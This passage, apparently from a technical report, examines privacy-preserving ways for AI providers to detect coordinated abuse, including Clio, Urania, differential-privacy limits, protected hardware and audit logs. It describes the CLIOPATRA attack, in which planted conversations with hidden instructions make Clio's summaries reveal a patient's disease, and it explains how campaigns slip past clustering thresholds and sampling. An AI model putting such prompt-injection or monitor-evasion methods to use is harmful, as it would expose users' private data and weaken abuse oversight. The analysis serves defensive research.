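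Khilar's fingerprints hide more by adding up all of an account's queries for the week, which makes any single query hard to separate from the rest. An account with only one query doesn't get this protection. Adding up the queries also prevents the provider from telling which of an account's queries matched another account's.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having employees read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

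1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and extracts facets, such as the language and what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. An embedding model turns each summary of a request into 768 numbers, and a standard clustering method, k-means, groups similar ones.
3. The program discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
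4. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. A model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the program removes those that could identify a person or a small group.
6. Clio arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on invented chats about harmful subjects, partly because some of those categories overlapped.

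To test privacy, the team ran 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10% of the conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries from the first step and none of the final cluster descriptions. A model that had scored 98% on 1,237 test examples made these judgements.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices. If each of a billion daily requests were a separate conversation, processing them all would cost about $490,000 a day, so a provider would probably analyse a sample.

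Clio has found coordinated abuse, including many accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts and removed them as a coordinated network. Clio also found accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Some of these operators varied their text enough to evade simple string matching, but Clio still grouped their requests together because they had similar meanings.

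These investigations lacked some of Clio's privacy protections. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The published privacy results therefore apply to Clio's use as a research tool. When Anthropic uses it against campaigns, privacy depends more on restricting who can see the output. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

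### What a minimum cluster size hides

If Anthropic kept Clio's minimum cluster size for safety work, Clio would miss small campaigns. With a minimum of 50 accounts, it would miss a campaign of 40 even if all the requests were identical. It could also miss a larger campaign whose requests cover so many subjects that they fall into hundreds of clusters.

Sampling raises the minimum size at which a campaign can be detected. If a provider analyses a million of its billion daily requests, a campaign needs to send about 50,000 requests a day for 50 of them to appear in the sample. Moonshot's relay, at about 30,000 a day, would contribute only about 30, while Alibaba's traffic at its peak would contribute about 3,000. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of clusters it uses, because an operator could use that number to estimate how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed.

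A minimum cluster size also protects privacy only if different accounts belong to different people, which isn't true in a campaign. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed this on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations into real chats and played an outsider who knew one patient's age, gender and one symptom. The outsider inserted 49 fake conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the patient's conversation. These brought the cluster to the minimum of 50, and hidden instructions in them made the summary name the patient's disease.

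The attack's success depended on the models inside the system. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack confidently identified the disease for 65% of patients and was almost never wrong. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the prompts, the share was 17%, and all of those answers were correct. Among 100,000 chats, the share with Claude models fell to 2%, even though the outsider now knew five symptoms. The average user's risk is therefore small in a large run, but those 2% would have no protection.

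In a further test, Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that gave away a disease. It gave more than half of them the best rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. The 98% score in Anthropic's own test is therefore weak evidence of how well the check catches leaks that someone causes deliberately.

This attack works only if the outsider can see the summaries, so it is a minor concern for internal safety work and a larger one for published results. In August 2026 Anthropic published summaries from a pilot that let outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic says outside testers couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an outsider who inserts conversations and then reads the published results.

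OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built similar systems. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into categories fixed in advance and publishes only totals for at least 100 users. This makes a summary less likely to leak details, but the system can't discover a kind of abuse that has no category yet.

### Adding noise to the summaries

Differential privacy replaces Clio's layers of precautions with a mathematical guarantee. A calculation is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance called δ. The parameter ε measures privacy loss, so a smaller ε means better protection. Calculations usually achieve this by adding random noise.

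*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a Clio-like system at Google. Urania adds noise when placing the cluster centres and counting the conversations in each cluster. A model then chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes each cluster's description receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so a hidden instruction in someone's chat can't reach it.

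The results below show how many topics in ordinary summaries also appeared in Urania's. The total ε is the sum of the parameters for the noisy steps, including the step that builds the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even an ε of 5 is a weak guarantee, because it allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times more likely. At that level, the number of clusters had already fallen from about 3,700 to 300. The lost topics probably include the small, unusual ones an investigator looks for. Models that compared individual summaries preferred Urania's between 62% and 70% of the time, but rated both kinds very low on how well they described the conversations.

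The noise makes deliberate leaks less reliable. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases they extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. With an ε of 50, the share rose to between 58% and 100%.

Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generators for, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer method with the same kind of guarantee and uses Urania as a baseline. Both papers are about describing how people use AI, so they don't show how well such summaries would reveal a campaign.

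### Why a private alarm misses small campaigns

Urania's guarantee applies to individual conversations. For someone with 30 conversations in the data, ε is 30 times larger, so the guarantee is weaker. To protect customers, a provider has to apply the definition to accounts, so that adding or removing everything one account sent changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε.

This has a direct consequence for detection. Suppose that a campaign uses *K* accounts, and let *p*₀ be the probability of an alarm with all of them in the data. Remove one account, and the probability becomes *p*₁. Remove another, and it becomes *p*₂. Each removal can lower the probability by at most a factor of e^ε (taking δ as zero), so

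*p*₀ ≤ e^ε × *p*₁ ≤ e^(2ε) × *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ e^(*K*ε) × *p*ₖ

After *K* removals only honest accounts remain, and the probability of an alarm is the false-alarm rate *α*. Therefore

power ≤ e^(*K*ε) × *α*

The table gives this limit for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| ε | 10 accounts | 50 accounts | 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01% | 1.05% | 1.65% |
| 0.01 | 1.11% | 1.65% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.72% | No limit | No limit |

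With an ε of 0.01, no alarm can catch a campaign of 50 accounts more than 1.65% of the time. With an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. The limit disappears once *K*ε exceeds ln(1/*α*), which is about 4.6 here. At an ε of 0.01, that takes 461 accounts. The Alibaba and Moonshot operations used thousands, so a provider could in principle detect them with strong privacy for each account.

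A simple alarm performs nearly as well as the formula allows. Suppose a provider counts the accounts that sent a certain template this week and knows how many honest accounts normally send it. The provider adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the count.

- With an ε of 0.1, the noisy count has to exceed the normal count by 39 to keep false alarms at 1%. A campaign of 50 accounts sets off the alarm 83% of the time.
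- With an ε of 0.01, the count has to exceed the normal one by 391. The same campaign sets off the alarm 1.65% of the time, exactly the limit.

Real detection would be worse, because the number of honest accounts also varies from week to week.

The privacy loss adds up over time. A weekly alarm with an ε of 0.01 has a total ε of up to 0.52 after a year, if the same accounts remain in the data. The formula then allows much more detection over the whole year, because customers have lost more privacy.

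The guarantee covers only whether there is an alarm. A list of suspects can't have the same protection, because a useful list depends heavily on what each account did. Suppose a program with an ε of 0.1 names an innocent account 0.1% of the time. Changing that account's behaviour from innocent to guilty means removing one set of records and adding another, which can raise the chance of naming it by at most a factor of e^0.2, to 0.12%. Urania has the same restriction, since it never releases which conversations belong to which summary.

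The provider therefore needs a separate step, with weaker privacy, to identify the accounts to act against. It can limit this step to weeks when an alarm goes off, so accounts keep the full privacy guarantee in other weeks. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the provider would still open honest customers' records in about one in a hundred weeks without a campaign.

### Analysis inside protected hardware

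Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's administrators can't read. The processor can send a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running there. A provider could encrypt stored conversations so that only an approved detection program can decrypt them.

This hides the text from employees, cloud administrators and anyone who steals the storage, but the program can still use every method that needs text. It could also compare requests from several business customers whose contracts don't let the provider's staff hold their text. Clio's "secure private environment" instead relies on access rules that authorised staff can satisfy.

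The hardware doesn't protect what the program outputs, so it doesn't help if the program prints suspicious conversations in full. An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone outside the detection team has to inspect the code and approve each change. That slows down analysts who want to try a new idea during an investigation. Protected hardware also has flaws. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read secrets from Intel's protected memory.

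### Opening text only after an alarm

With staged access, analysts start with the least revealing records and need a reason to open the next kind. A provider could organise it as follows:

1. A program looks for links in payment hashes and request times.
2. For accounts that it flags, another program compares embeddings.
3. If their questions look coordinated too, a model summarises them.
4. An analyst who still suspects a campaign asks a second employee to approve access to a sample of the text.

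In the earlier example, 24,000 of 10 million accounts were fraudulent. If the first two steps together catch 60% of these and flag 0.1% of honest accounts, analysts could then ask to open text from 14,400 fraudulent and 9,976 honest accounts, about 0.24% of all accounts. If reading the text confirms 90% of the flagged fraudulent accounts, the provider catches 54% of all fraudulent accounts.

The provider misses this 40% because it doesn't look at text first. It would include campaigns with separate cards and independent timing, which the provider might have detected from their questions alone. Staged access also limits who reads the text, but the provider still has to store it, so a thief or a court could obtain it.

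An audit log should record who opened which conversation, when, for what reason and with whose approval. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and someone outside the provider keeps a recent copy, the provider can't delete or alter an entry without being detected. A log doesn't prevent an employee from misusing access, but an auditor can use it to calculate what share of the opened conversations belonged to innocent people. If that share is high, the earlier steps are too weak to justify reading anyone's text.

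### Filters that reveal other people's questions

A detector that pools everyone's queries can leak information through its decisions. Pooling helps it catch campaigns spread across many accounts, but it also makes one customer's result depend on what another customer asked. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that an outsider can learn about other users' queries by sending carefully chosen ones and watching how such a detector responds.

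Blacklight, a filter that compares each query with everyone's recent ones, illustrates the problem. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that somebody recently asked a certain question about a secret merger. A filter of this kind rejects almost every repeat and 0.1% of new questions. If it rejects the question when an outsider sends it, the probability that somebody else recently asked it rises from 0.1% to about 50%. A filter with fewer false alarms would reveal even more.

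The provider can require matches with several accounts before it rejects anything, but an outsider can supply all but one of those accounts, as in the attack on Clio. The provider can also add enough noise for account-level privacy, but then the limit on detecting small campaigns applies to the filter too. Khilar repeats the warning about side channels and recommends human review before any enforcement. With review, a query no longer triggers an immediate visible response, but an employee may have to read the conversations that the filter matched.

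Filtering can also undermine a privacy guarantee elsewhere in the system. Debenedetti and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates from training data before differentially private training invalidated the guarantee, because one person's record could determine whether other records stayed in the data. The same could happen to the noisy count of accounts if the provider first removes groups that look like a class or a company. One extra account could determine whether a group of 200 counts as a class, which would change the total by 200 instead of 1. Noise designed to hide a change of 1 would be too small to hide that account's presence.
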